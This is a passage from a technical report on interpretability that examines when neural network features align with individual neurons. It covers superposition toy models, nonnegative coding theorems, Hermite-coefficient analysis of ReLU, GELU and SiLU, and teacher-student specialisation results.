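If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron's activation is 2. It adds 1 to y₁, which is correct, but also adds 4 to y₂, which should be 0. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the activation is 1/2. The neuron then adds 1 to y₂, which is correct, and only 1/4 to y₁, which should be 0. With input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1, each feature would add a false 1 to the other's output. The unequal weights therefore reduce the interference in y₁ but increase it in y₂.

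A second neuron removes most of the error in y₂. It activates when x₁ is positive and subtracts enough from y₂ to make it negative, so the output ReLU sets it to 0. The network still gets y₂ wrong when x₁ and x₂ are both present, because the second neuron also suppresses the correct value, but this is rare if the features are sparse.

### Computing 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons

More recent experiments use a related task, in which a network with 50 hidden ReLU neurons has to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 features. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task and described a naive solution that computes 50 of the functions with one neuron each and ignores the rest. For features uniform between −1 and 1, an ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its feature is present. Half the functions are ignored, so the naive loss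 is 1/12, or 0.083, per feature. The paper's network had a lower loss, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. The network passed its inputs through random directions that were not quite orthogonal, which mixed small amounts of other features into the targets. Without this mixing, the network did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs. When Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on clean targets, its loss immediately returned to the naive level. For dense features, with p of about 0.2 or more, trained networks typically represented half of the features with one neuron each.

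In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that changing the loss function changed what networks learned. They used clean targets with p = 0.02. Networks trained on squared error learned half of the 100 functions perfectly and ignored the rest, while those trained on the mean fourth power of the error learned all 100 about equally well. The other exponents above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave the same kind of solution as the fourth power.

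Raising the exponent in the loss favours small errors on many features over large errors on a few, which discourages dedicating neurons to single features. Suppose a network can replace an error of 1 on one output with errors of 1/2 on four outputs. The sum of squares is 1 in both cases, so squared error favours neither. The sum of fourth powers falls from 1 to 1/4, so a fourth-power loss favours the four smaller errors.

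The shared solution was again clearly organised by neuron. Each feature had large positive weights, averaging 0.34, on five to seven of the 50 neurons, and weights of about −0.02 on the rest. Each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also moved the hidden values produced by one feature onto the neurons of another feature that used equally many. The strongest output was then always the second feature, so the choice of neurons, rather than the exact values, identified the feature. They found the same solution when they first mapped the features to random directions, so it didn't depend on the features lying along the input coordinates.

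Under squared error, these networks used dedicated neurons, whereas the absolute-value networks shared neurons once features were sparse enough. Part of the difference may be due to the absolute-value networks' output ReLU, which removes negative interference; these networks have a linear output instead. The target functions and importances also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

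### Toy models with other activation functions at the output

*The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* compares ReLU with GELU, SiLU, sigmoid, tanh and SoLU, a function that makes each neuron's activation depend on the others in its layer. With 10 features and 5 hidden dimensions, the GELU and SiLU models usually put at most two features on a neuron. With two features and one hidden dimension, the GELU and SiLU models often stored only one feature at sparsities where the ReLU model stored both.

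These results are about superposition, not alignment with neurons, because the study changed the activation function only at the output and the linear hidden layer could rotate freely. Elhage and colleagues published a replication by Sachan of Redwood Research alongside their paper. Sachan reports that the boundary between storing features separately and storing them in superposition depends strongly on the activation function, but this result has the same limit because the replicated model also had a linear hidden layer.

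All the toy models above that have a nonlinear hidden layer use ReLU there, so they can't show whether GELU or SiLU would favour the neuron axes as strongly.

### How to read a training run

With a ReLU hidden layer, the input weights show which features each neuron carries. Their absolute size means little when the output weights are separate, because multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive constant and dividing its output weights by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged. Before plotting the absolute-value networks, Elhage and colleagues therefore rescaled each neuron so that its largest input weight had magnitude 1. They also warn against using the loss to compare superposition across sparsity levels, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

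One trained network isn't enough to tell whether sharing neurons between features lowers the loss or happened by chance. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that random starting weights can make a neuron polysemantic by assigning it several features, even when there are more neurons than features. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer describe a way to initialise and train toy models so that they become monosemantic, apparently without a higher loss in some cases. Training from many random starting points is therefore worthwhile. The lowest-loss network is the best evidence of which arrangement the task favours, and the full set shows which arrangements training usually produces.

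One should also check whether each neuron's pre-activations cross zero over the data. If they are always positive, ReLU leaves them unchanged, and if they are always negative, the neuron always outputs zero. If no pre-activation in the layer is ever negative, the layer can rotate without raising the loss, as long as its biases adjust to keep the pre-activations from going negative. Any alignment in its weights must then have a cause other than ReLU.

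## Adding the cost of activity: when nonnegative codes align with neurons

The hidden bias that removes the loss from rotated storage also raises activity. In the two-neuron layer at p = 0.1, the average squared activity with aligned storage, summed over both neurons, is 2p/3 = 0.067. At 45 degrees, the second neuron's bias of 0.707 adds 0.5 and raises the total to 0.567, more than eight times as much. A rotation of only 10 degrees adds 0.044. If training penalises activity, aligned storage therefore has the lower loss again, although both layers reproduce the features perfectly.

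Neuroscientists have studied this trade-off because a biological neuron can't fire at a negative rate and firing uses energy. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact condition under which the lowest-energy nonnegative code gives each neuron at most one feature.

### One mixed neuron against two separate ones

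Their model is a linear autoencoder with nonnegative hidden values:

z = W_in s + b_in
s = W_out z + b_out
z ≥ 0.

Here s contains the features and z the activities of the hidden neurons, which outnumber the features. The code must reproduce every feature exactly. Among the codes that do, the optimal one minimises

⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²),

where angle brackets denote an average over the data, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how much weights cost relative to activity.

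Consider a neuron that carries two features, z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b. If the features have mean zero and are uncorrelated, its average squared activity is

w₁²⟨s₁²⟩ + w₂²⟨s₂²⟩ + b².

Two separate neurons with the same weights, and biases b₁ and b₂, have a total of

w₁²⟨s₁²⟩ + w₂²⟨s₂²⟩ + b₁² + b₂².

Only the biases differ, so mixing uses less activity when b² < b₁² + b₂². The bias that minimises activity is just large enough to keep the neuron from going negative, so it depends on the lowest value the neuron's weighted sum ever takes.

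Suppose both features have a minimum of −1 and both weights are 1. Each separate neuron needs a bias of 1, while the mixed neuron's bias depends on the lowest value the sum of the two features can reach.

| Lowest value of s₁ + s₂ | Squared bias, mixed neuron | Squared biases, separate neurons | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (both reach −1 together) | 4 | 2 | separate |
| −1.41 | 2 | 2 | equal |
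| −1.2 | 1.44 | 2 | mixed |

One mixed neuron can't replace two separate ones, because a single number doesn't determine two features. A full rotation doesn't help in the last case either. At 45 degrees, one neuron carries (s₁ + s₂)/√2, with a squared bias of 0.72. The other carries (s₁ − s₂)/√2, with a squared bias of 2 if s₁ can be −1 while s₂ is 1. The total is 2.72, compared with 2 without the rotation.

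The saving requires a spare neuron. Suppose a third neuron carries c(s₁ + s₂), and the weights of the two separate neurons are reduced so that each feature's squared input weights still add up to the same total. The squared biases fall by 2c² − 1.44c² = 0.56c². The two feature directions are no longer orthogonal, which increases the squared readout weights, but only in proportion to c⁴. For small enough c, the saving is larger than the increase whatever the value of λ, so λ doesn't affect whether the optimal code contains mixed neurons. Dorrell and colleagues use the same argument in their proof.

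### The range condition

For the general theorem, subtract its mean from each feature to get s̄, and flip the feature's sign if necessary so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The optimal code then gives each neuron at most one feature if and only if every weight vector w that mixes features satisfies

(min wᵀs̄)² + Σ_{j≠k} w_j w_k ⟨s̄_j s̄_k⟩ > Σ_j (w_j min s̄_j)².

The minima are over the data points. The left side contains the mixed neuron's squared bias and the effect of correlations on its activity, and the right side contains the squared biases of the separate neurons. If even one w violates the inequality, the optimal code contains mixed neurons.

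An equivalent condition is easier to draw. The matrix F has (min s̄_j)² on the diagonal and −⟨s̄_j s̄_k⟩ elsewhere. If F is positive definite, as it often is, the points y with yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid for more than two features. The optimal code is aligned if and only if this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every data point. In the example above, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The hull of data with s₁ + s₂ ≥ −1.41 can just contain this circle, but a cut at −1.2 goes through it.

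Correlations tilt and stretch the ellipse, but it never extends further along a feature's axis than that feature's minimum, so it always fits inside the full rectangle of possible values. If the data include every corner of that rectangle, the optimal code is aligned however strongly the features are correlated. For example, suppose two features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and agree 98% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.96. For w = (1, −1), the left side of the inequality is 4 − 1.92 = 2.08 and the right side is 2, so separate neurons are still optimal, though only narrowly.

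*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) had already proved alignment for independent features with mean zero, equal variance and a common symmetric range. Independent features can reach any combination of their extremes. If both features range from −1 to 1, a neuron that carries 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂ needs a bias of 1.4 to stay nonnegative, or 1.96 when squared. Separate neurons with the same weights need biases of 0.8 and 0.6, whose squares sum to 1.

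Because the condition depends so heavily on extreme values, a single data point can determine whether the optimal code is aligned or mixed. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset whose convex hull just enclosed the ellipse, and when they removed one point, the optimal code changed from aligned to mixed. They also generated many other datasets, and the theorem correctly predicted which ones gave aligned codes, while a measure of statistical dependence between the features did not.

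This sensitivity comes from the demand for exact reconstruction. In another example, Dorrell and colleagues used the four corners of a square as data, and gave one corner a probability of only 0.01. The optimal code aligned with neurons when reconstruction errors were heavily penalized. When they reduced the penalty, the optimal code reproduced the rare corner badly and mixed the features. If some error is allowed, a corner therefore has to occur often enough for the optimal code to reproduce it well.

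### Tests in nonlinear networks

Dorrell and colleagues tested whether the shape of the joint range also matters in nonlinear networks. They trained one network with 25 hidden ReLU neurons on 81-pixel images, each divided into nine regions and with a single pixel switched on. The network had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region, each as a number from one to nine. Training penalised squared weights and squared activity.

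When all combinations of region and position were equally common, each hidden neuron encoded only region or only position. Removing combinations from one corner of the joint range caused neurons to mix the two, although removing a single combination wasn't enough. Correlating the two outputs while keeping the full range caused less mixing than removing corner combinations, even when both changes created the same statistical dependence. Removing combinations along the diagonals, starting from the centre, didn't cause mixing.

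A nonlinear autoencoder with three features and six hidden neurons showed the same pattern. So did an image autoencoder whose hidden neurons could each take only ten values, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to ReLU. These tests support the direction of the effect but not the theorem's exact threshold.

Whittington and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers to recover linear combinations of features from inputs distorted by cubing. The early layers mixed features, and only the later layers aligned them with neurons. The researchers suggest that early layers can't align features while they are still undoing the distortion, because the theory applies to activity that depends linearly on the features.

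### Opposite ReLU pairs remove the preference for signed features

The restriction to linear codes is also needed for Whittington and colleagues' second theorem, which covers features that reach the network already mixed. Their original paper didn't explicitly require the hidden activity to be linear in the features. A correction in a later version adds this requirement and gives a counterexample showing that the theorem can fail without it.

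The counterexample has two independent features, uniform between −1 and 1, and four ReLU neurons. Rotate the features by 45 degrees to get u and v, and let the neurons compute ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). Subtracting the second neuron from the first returns u, and subtracting the fourth from the third returns v, so the readout recovers both features exactly without a bias. Every neuron mixes the features, yet the average squared activity is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same total of squared readout weights.

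The rotation angle does not affect the total squared activity. For any input, one neuron in each pair is zero, so the squared activities add up to u² + v², which equals s₁² + s₂². Aligned pairs therefore also have an average squared activity of 2/3. The layer can store signed features along any orthogonal directions with the same average squared activity, because each pair of ReLU neurons behaves like one linear neuron.

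Sparse nonnegative features are different. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) shows that splitting a single nonnegative variable between oppositely directed neurons isn't more efficient if the variable's probability of being zero exceeds its squared mean divided by its mean square. For the uniform toy features used earlier, this means 1 − p > 3p/4, or p below 0.57. Since the result covers only one variable, it doesn't settle whether a nonlinear code for two sparse features would mix them.

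### When every optimal code has the same neurons

Researchers would like to know whether two networks trained on the same task will contain the same neurons. As in a linear layer, the readout can undo any rotation of an optimal code's hidden vectors, and the rotation does not increase the penalty on activity or weights. Only the requirement that activity be nonnegative can rule out the rotated code.

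Suppose each neuron is sometimes active alone. An orthogonal transformation keeps these single-neuron vectors at right angles. If it also keeps them nonnegative, no two of them can share an active neuron, so the transformation can only reorder the neurons.

*Convex Efficient Coding* generalises this result using a family of ellipses centred on the neurons' average activity. If the convex hull of the hidden vectors encloses at least one of these ellipses, and the hull and ellipse meet only in the way a further technical condition allows, then permutations are the only orthogonal transformations that keep the code nonnegative. Every optimal code then has the same neurons up to reordering. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington conjecture that these sufficient conditions are also necessary.

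Uniqueness doesn't imply alignment, since the same set of polysemantic neurons could appear in every optimal code. The wider argument also relies on the optimisation problem being convex, which generally requires more neurons than data points, but large networks train on far more data points than they have neurons.

### ReLU networks trained with weight decay

Dorrell and colleagues compare their two constraints to ReLU and weight decay, a common training method that penalises squared weights. But weight decay can't replace the activity penalty, because rotating a layer doesn't change the sum of its squared weights. Dorrell and colleagues prove that, for features stored at a given strength, any orthogonal storage minimises the weight cost, so in their model only the activity cost distinguishes aligned from rotated storage.

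Experiments by Whittington and colleagues support this. They trained linear networks with one hidden layer on six independent features. The neurons aligned with individual features only when training combined nonnegativity, an activity penalty and a weight penalty. Removing any one of the three produced neurons that mixed features.

Weight decay can still favour the axes if it also applies to biases. In the two-neuron layer at 45 degrees, the hidden bias adds 0.5 to the sum of squares, and the output bias that cancels it adds another 0.5. Aligned storage needs neither bias, so its penalty is lower.

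The form of the activity penalty matters too. If training penalises average activity rather than its square, a mixed neuron with a bias of 2 receives the same penalty as two separate neurons with biases of 1 each, provided the features have mean zero. Dorrell and colleagues confirm that such a penalty guarantees only a tie, even when all the corners are present.

For sparse features, the squared penalty mainly discourages negative weights. At p = 0.1, two neurons that carry x₁ and x₂ separately have a total average squared activity of 0.067. One neuron that carries x₁ + x₂ has only slightly more, 0.072, because the features rarely occur together. A neuron that carries x₁ − x₂ needs a bias of 1 to stay nonnegative, which raises its average squared activity to 1.06. Rotated storage therefore has a much higher penalty, because orthogonal directions that mix the same two features need at least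 one negative weight.

The theorem also leaves out superposition, since it assumes more neurons than features.

### The small negative outputs of GELU and SiLU

GELU outputs can fall to about −0.17 and SiLU outputs to about −0.28, so neither function is nonnegative. We can estimate the effect simply by keeping the linear model but allowing activities down to −d instead of zero. Every bias can then be smaller by d.

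For two features that reach −1 together, the squared biases become (2 − d)² for the mixed neuron and 2(1 − d)² for the separate ones. The difference, 2 − d², is 2 for ReLU, 1.97 for GELU and 1.92 for SiLU, so the negative outputs hardly matter at this scale. The threshold for mixing, which is the lowest value of s₁ + s₂ at which both options cost the same, also moves only slightly, from −1.41 for ReLU to −1.34 for GELU and −1.30 for SiLU.

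At smaller scales the negative outputs matter much more. If the weights shrink until each feature reaches only −0.085, even the mixed neuron stays above −0.17 without a bias, and the cost of mixing disappears for GELU. For SiLU it disappears when each feature reaches only −0.14. A weight penalty discourages such small activities, because the readout needs larger weights to amplify them.

This estimate isn't a proof for GELU or SiLU, because it treats each as a straight line with a floor. The actual functions curve before they reach their minimum, and they rise again for more negative inputs.

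## Checking whether the task needs the nonlinearity

A layer that only has to store features can often avoid the penalty for rotation, because positive biases keep its neurons on the straight part of ReLU. This doesn't work if the layer has to compute a nonlinear function of its features, because neurons that stay on the straight part produce an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant), and a linear readout of that is still affine.

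A first check for any layer is therefore to fit the best affine function from its inputs to the outputs it should produce. If the fit is perfect, the layer can do its task without the nonlinearity, and biases can again remove the penalty for rotation. Reducing any remaining error requires the activation function. The result depends on the data as well as the target function. If the target is ReLU(x) and x is uniform between −1 and 1, the best straight line, x/2 + 1/4, leaves a fifth of the target's variance unexplained. If x instead lies between 0 and 1, the target is simply x and a line fits exactly.

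A remaining error doesn't prove that neurons must point in particular directions. The function x₁² + x₂², for example, is nonlinear but keeps the same value when the input is rotated, because it is the input's squared length. To find which directions a task fixes, we need to split the activation function into linear, quadratic and higher-order parts and see what each part requires.

### Hermite coefficients

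Let z be a pre-activation that follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one. The plain powers 1, z, z² and so on make poor building blocks because they overlap. For instance, z² has an average of 1, so it contains a constant. Hermite polynomials remove these overlaps:

H₀ = 1
H₁ = z
H₂ = (z² − 1)/√2
H₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6
H₄ = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24.

The normalized Hermite polynomials H_k(z) each have a mean square of 1, and the product of any two different ones averages zero. The Hermite coefficient of order k, c_k, is the average of f(z)H_k(z). The terms c_k H_k(z) sum to f(z), and the squares c_k² sum to the mean square of f, so each c_k² is the part of that mean square due to order k.

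For ReLU, only positive z contribute. Over that half of the distribution, z, z³, z⁵ and z⁷ contribute 1, 2, 8 and 48 to the average, each divided by √(2π). At order 4, we need z⁵ − 6z³ + 3z, which gives 8 − 12 + 3 = −1. Dividing by √(2π) and √24 gives c₄ = −0.081. The other orders work the same way:

| Order k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_k² for ReLU | 0.1592 | 0.25 | 0.0796 | 0 | 0.0066 | 0 | 0.0020 |

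The coefficients at odd orders above 1 are zero because ReLU is z/2 + |z|/2, and |z| is even. For even k of at least 2, the size of c_k is (k−3)!!/√(2πk!), where the double factorial multiplies every second number from k−3 down to 1, and (−1)!! counts as 1. *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design* (Ge, Lee and Ma, 2017) gives this formula with the double factorial squared, which appears to be a slip. Squaring it makes no difference at orders 2 and 4 but triples c₆. The squared coefficients up to order 6 would then add up to 0.513, which is more than ReLU's mean square of 0.5. With the formula above, they add up to 0.497.

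Removing the constant and linear terms from ReLU leaves a variance of 0.091. The second-order term accounts for 88% of this and the fourth-order term for 7%.

### The loss as a sum over orders

Ge and colleagues use these coefficients to analyse a network that learns from another network. The teacher outputs the sum of t_i f(u_i·x) over its neurons, where u_i is a weight vector and t_i a readout weight. The student outputs the sum of a_i f(w_i·x). The inputs are independent Gaussian variables with variance one, the neurons have no biases, and all weight vectors have length 1. Their Theorem 2.1 gives the student's mean squared error as

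L = Σ_k c_k² ‖Σ_i t_i u_i^⊗k − Σ_i a_i w_i^⊗k‖² + constant.

The constant comes from noise in the targets. The order-k tensor u^⊗k is the array of all products of k entries of u. At order 1 it is u itself, and at order 2 it is a matrix with entries u₁², u₁u₂ and so on. The squared norm ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. The loss therefore compares teacher and student separately at each order, and c_k² weights the mismatch at order k.

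The proof uses the fact that, for unit vectors u and w, the average of the product of Hermite polynomials H_j(u·x)H_k(w·x) is (u·w)^k if j = k, and zero otherwise. The average product of two neurons is therefore the sum of c_k²(u·w)^k over all orders k. Since (u·w)^k is also the inner product of the two order-k tensors, multiplying out the squared error gives the theorem.

When the task was only to reproduce such Gaussian features, all storage angles worked equally well. Here the inputs are again Gaussian, but the teacher's weight vectors single out particular directions.

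### What each order fixes

At order 1, the loss compares only the weighted sums of the weight vectors. For example, a teacher with three neurons that each carry one feature, and readout weights of 1, has the sum (1, 1, 1). A student with the same readout weights and the weight vectors (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) has the same sum, although each of its neurons mixes all three features.

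This student also matches the teacher at order 2. When the readout weights are equal, order 2 compares sums of squared projections, and for orthogonal directions these sums are the same at every angle. In two dimensions,

(x₁ cos t + x₂ sin t)² + (x₂ cos t − x₁ sin t)² = x₁² + x₂².

Order 4 does detect the rotation. Replacing x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ by its version at 45 degrees gives

((x₁ + x₂)/√2)⁴ + ((x₂ − x₁)/√2)⁴ = x₁⁴/2 + 3x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴/2,

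and the new term in x₁²x₂² reveals the mixing. For an angle t, the squared mismatch between the order-4 tensors is 2 sin²(2t). However, ReLU's squared coefficient at order 4 is only a twelfth of that at order 2, so the penalty is small. For the three-neuron student, all orders from 4 upward add up to a loss of 0.049, or about 5% of the variance of the teacher's output.

When the readout weights are unequal, rotation also changes the order-2 part of the teacher. If the weights are 2 and 1, this part is proportional to 2x₁² + x₂², apart from a constant. Rotating the two neurons by 45 degrees changes it to 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂².

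The theorem covers a single output, but most layers have many, and their squared errors add up. Two orthogonal neurons can therefore rotate into each other without a penalty at order 2 only if their readout weights are equal for every output. This condition is never met when each output has to be its own function of one feature.

The formula for the average product of two neurons gives the size of this effect for two Gaussian features and two ReLU neurons rotated by 45 degrees. The readout and output constant are fitted to minimise the loss. Aligned neurons would have no loss in any of these cases. The last column assumes that other parts of the network can supply any linear function of the inputs.

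| Target | Variance lost | Variance lost with a linear path |
|---|---|---|
| one output, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) | 15% | 4% |
| two outputs, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) | 30% | 15% |

Hidden biases help the rotated layer much less here than in the storage task. With two outputs and no linear path, raising the biases until ReLU rarely clips only reduces the loss from 30% to about 27%. The layer then computes the best affine function, and the remaining 27% is the part of ReLU that no affine function can reproduce. A bias b multiplies ReLU's squared second Hermite coefficient, c₂², by e^(−b²). At b = 2 this factor is 0.018, so the neuron has very little curvature.

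Spare neurons loosen the constraint much more. In two dimensions, any quadratic function ax₁² + bx₁x₂ + cx₂² is a weighted sum of the squared projections onto any three directions, provided no two are parallel. A student with three neurons can therefore match the teacher's second-order terms for every output without placing a neuron on either axis. Matching the fourth-order terms this way takes five neurons. So a wide layer can approximate a task well without using the teacher's directions, even when the task clearly needs a nonlinearity.

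### When two networks must share neurons

The Hermite argument assumes Gaussian inputs and a known teacher. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, avoid both assumptions by comparing two networks that solve the same task. Suppose that in each of two consecutive layers, an affine map converts network A's pre-activations into network B's without losing information. With no nonlinearity between the layers, the first map could be any rotation. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if the layers are separated by ReLU or by softplus, the smooth function log(1 + eᶻ), every neuron of A used for the task must match a single neuron of B.

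The task uses a ReLU neuron if the data fall on both sides of the boundary where the neuron's pre-activation is zero, the next layer gives the neuron a nonzero weight, and no other neuron has the same boundary. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) together compute |x|, but they share the boundary x = 0, so they count as one neuron.

The proof for ReLU compares where the two networks' slopes jump. When an input crosses the boundary where a used neuron's pre-activation is zero, the slope of the next layer's pre-activations jumps. An affine map that preserves all information can't remove this jump, so network B must have a jump at the same inputs. B's jumps occur only where one of its pre-activations is zero. Two affine functions that are zero on the same flat boundary are multiples of each other, so the pre-activations of the matching neurons in the two networks differ only by a constant factor.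 This factor can be negative, because ReLU(−z) equals ReLU(z) − z and the next affine map can absorb the linear difference.

For two neurons, the argument rules out a 45-degree rotation. If A has pre-activations x₁ and x₂, its next layer bends along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. If B has the rotated pre-activations, its next layer bends along x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₂ instead. No affine map between the next layers can make these lines match.

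Softplus has no kink, so the proof uses its curvature. Along a straight line through the input space, each neuron's second derivative is a bump centred where its pre-activation is zero. The faster the pre-activation changes along the line, the narrower the bump. Yamins and Nayebi take Fourier transforms, which split a curve into waves of different frequencies. The narrowest bumps dominate at high frequencies, so one can identify them in both networks, subtract them and repeat with the next narrowest. This matches every used neuron of A with a neuron of B that has the same pre-activation. For softplus, a used neuron must vary over the data and have a nonzero outgoing weight. Further conditions exclude duplicate neurons and combinations whose curvature cancels.

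Yamins and Nayebi only sketch how such a proof might go for GELU. They expect the result for adjacent layers to hold for GELU too, because it also has a characteristic pattern of curvature.

The theorem gives a lower bound on how many neurons must match. Let m be the smallest number of used neurons that any network of the given architecture needs to reach a chosen loss, and let d be the number of neurons in A's layer. If A reaches that loss, at least a fraction m/d of its neurons match neurons in B. For a layer of 100 neurons and a task that needs at least 60, the bound is 60%. Yamins and Nayebi did not measure m for any real network. They expect m/d to be moderate or high in large trained models, because adding neurons to such models keeps improving them, and they suggest estimating it by pruning or narrowing layers.

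Real networks match each other only approximately. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments by Thobani and colleagues on image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. The classifiers' activations matched closely up to a linear map before each nonlinearity, and less well after it. When the match is approximate, the bound m/d shrinks by an amount that depends on the mismatch and on a constant that Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate.

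That constant matters for smooth functions. Under the exact theorem, a softplus neuron counts as used even if its pre-activation varies only between −0.1 and 0.1, and softplus differs from a straight line there by at most about z²/8, or 0.00125. Rotating such neurons would hardly change the next layer, so networks that almost match could still differ by a large rotation. So we can't use the exact theorem to determine how strongly a smooth activation function favours the axes.

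This result shows only that the same axes recur across networks, not that those axes represent interpretable features. For example, if the task is to output max(0, x₁ − x₂), every network that satisfies the conditions needs a neuron along (1, −1), which mixes two features. The theorem of Ge and colleagues has the same limit because it compares the student with the teacher's weight vectors, which can be any mixture of features. A nonlinear task therefore fixes the directions along which the output must be nonlinear, but these are feature directions only if the task applies a nonlinear function to each feature separately.

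Yamins and Nayebi find such privileged axes in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They find them among the hidden neurons of each layer's multilayer perceptron, which applies the elementwise activation function, but not in the residual stream, the vector that carries information from layer to layer.

### How much data a student needs to find the teacher's neurons

Even if aligned neurons have the lowest loss, training may not find them. Physicists have studied this in the soft committee machine, a network with K hidden neurons, N inputs and equal, fixed readout weights. A student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network of the same size, whose hidden neurons have orthogonal weight vectors. The student is unspecialised if each of its neurons overlaps equally with all the teacher's neurons, and specialised if each neuron's overlap with one teacher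 neuron differs from its overlap with the others.

Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, calculated which state a student network reaches for a given amount of data. They treated training as a noisy search at equilibrium, in the limit of strong noise. The amount of data, α, is the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature (the noise level).

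| Hidden neurons | ReLU | Sigmoidal function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | gradual, from α = 6.1 | gradual, from α = 23.7 |
| 5 (sigmoidal) or 10 (ReLU) | gradual, from α = 6.2 | sudden, at α = 46.6 |
| very many | gradual, from α = 6.3 | sudden, at α = 69.1 |

The kind of transition can be compared between the two functions, but the values of α can't, because they depend on how one scales the functions. With ReLU, specialisation grows continuously from zero. With the S-shaped sigmoidal function and three or more hidden neurons, the best state switches abruptly from unspecialised to specialised (a first-order transition), a 1998 result that Oostwal and colleagues confirmed. A poorly performing state also remains locally stable for any amount of data, so a student can stay stuck in it. Simulations with 50 inputs and 4 hidden neurons agreed with both predictions.

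*Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2026) extends the ReLU result to any noise level for large K. Specialisation begins when the number of examples per weight exceeds 2π/β + 0.57, where β is the inverse of the temperature. Even without noise, a student with 10,000 weights would need about 5,700 examples to specialise. Below the threshold, adding examples leaves the error at 0.091.

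The Hermite coefficients explain these numbers, though this calculation isn't taken from either paper. Let R be the dot product between a student neuron and its own teacher neuron, both scaled to length 1. For large K, once the student matches order 1, its error is the sum of c_k²(1 − R^k) over all orders k from 2 upward. At R = 0 this sum is 0.091 for ReLU, so an unspecialised student has learned only the linear part of the task.

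Noise works against specialisation, because few weight vectors have a large overlap with any given direction. In the strong-noise formula, this adds a penalty of −½ ln(1 − R²) per neuron, which is about R²/2 when R is small. The order-2 term reduces the error, which offsets the penalty by αc₂²R². For ReLU, specialisation begins when this offset exceeds the penalty, at α = 1/(2c₂²) = 2π, or 6.3. The sigmoidal function is odd apart from a constant, so its order-2 coefficient is zero and its first nonlinear term is proportional to R³. For small R, this term is smaller than the penalty, so specialisation can't grow gradually from zero and has to appear in a jump. The same formula predicts this jump at α ≈ 69, to an overlap of about 0.75. GELU and SiLU should behave more like ReLU, since they also consist of a linear part and an even part.

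These analyses assume that each student neuron overlaps equally with all the teacher's neurons except at most one, so they leave out a student whose neurons span the same space as the teacher's but are rotated within it. With equal readout weights, such a student matches the teacher perfectly at order 2. If each of its neurons mixes many teacher neurons, its error is 0.011, compared with 0.091 for the unspecialised student. So for ReLU, about seven eighths of the improvement comes from spanning the right space and one eighth from aligning with individual neurons.

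A ReLU student can also settle into a state where R is negative. A neuron then points away from its teacher neuron, and the others together supply the missing linear term, since ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z. Oostwal and colleagues found that for very large K this state has exactly the same error as the ordinary specialised one. The neurons still lie along the teacher's axes, but with the opposite sign.

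An equilibrium calculation doesn't describe the path that gradient descent takes. Ge and colleagues trained ReLU students on noiseless targets, with fresh examples at every step and various learning rates, and the error did not reach zero even though a perfect solution existed. Livni and colleagues had reported the same failure earlier. When Ge and colleagues gave the student an activation function made only of ReLU's order-2 and order-4 parts, training recovered the teacher's neurons up to reordering.

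They also constructed a different loss for which every local minimum corresponds to the teacher's neurons, up to reordering, sign and a slight rescaling. The proof assumes positive readout weights and a nonzero order-4 coefficient. A simpler version of the loss had false minima when the teacher's readout weights were too unequal, often with a student neuron that mixed several teacher neurons. With the ordinary loss, extra neurons seem to make training easier, but they also give the student more ways to match the teacher's output using different directions. A student wide enough to train well may therefore not contain the teacher's neurons.

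## Calculating how GELU and SiLU behave at small inputs

Softplus neurons with small pre-activations count as used in the theorem of Yamins and Nayebi, although they are nearly linear. GELU and SiLU raise the same problem, because how strongly they distinguish the neuron axes from other directions depends on the input scale s. The calculations below measure this dependence and are this report's own, except where the text names a source.

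### The even part

Only the even part of each function can distinguish the axes. This part is |z|/2 for ReLU, z(Φ(z) − ½) for GELU and (z/2)tanh(z/2) for SiLU, and the rest is z/2 in all three cases. Near zero, Φ(z) − ½ is about z/√(2π), so GELU's even part is about z²/2.51. Similarly, tanh(z/2) is about z/2, so SiLU's even part is about z²/4. Far from zero, both even parts approach |z|/2, the even part of ReLU. The table gives the size of the even part relative to the linear part z/2.

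| Size of z | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
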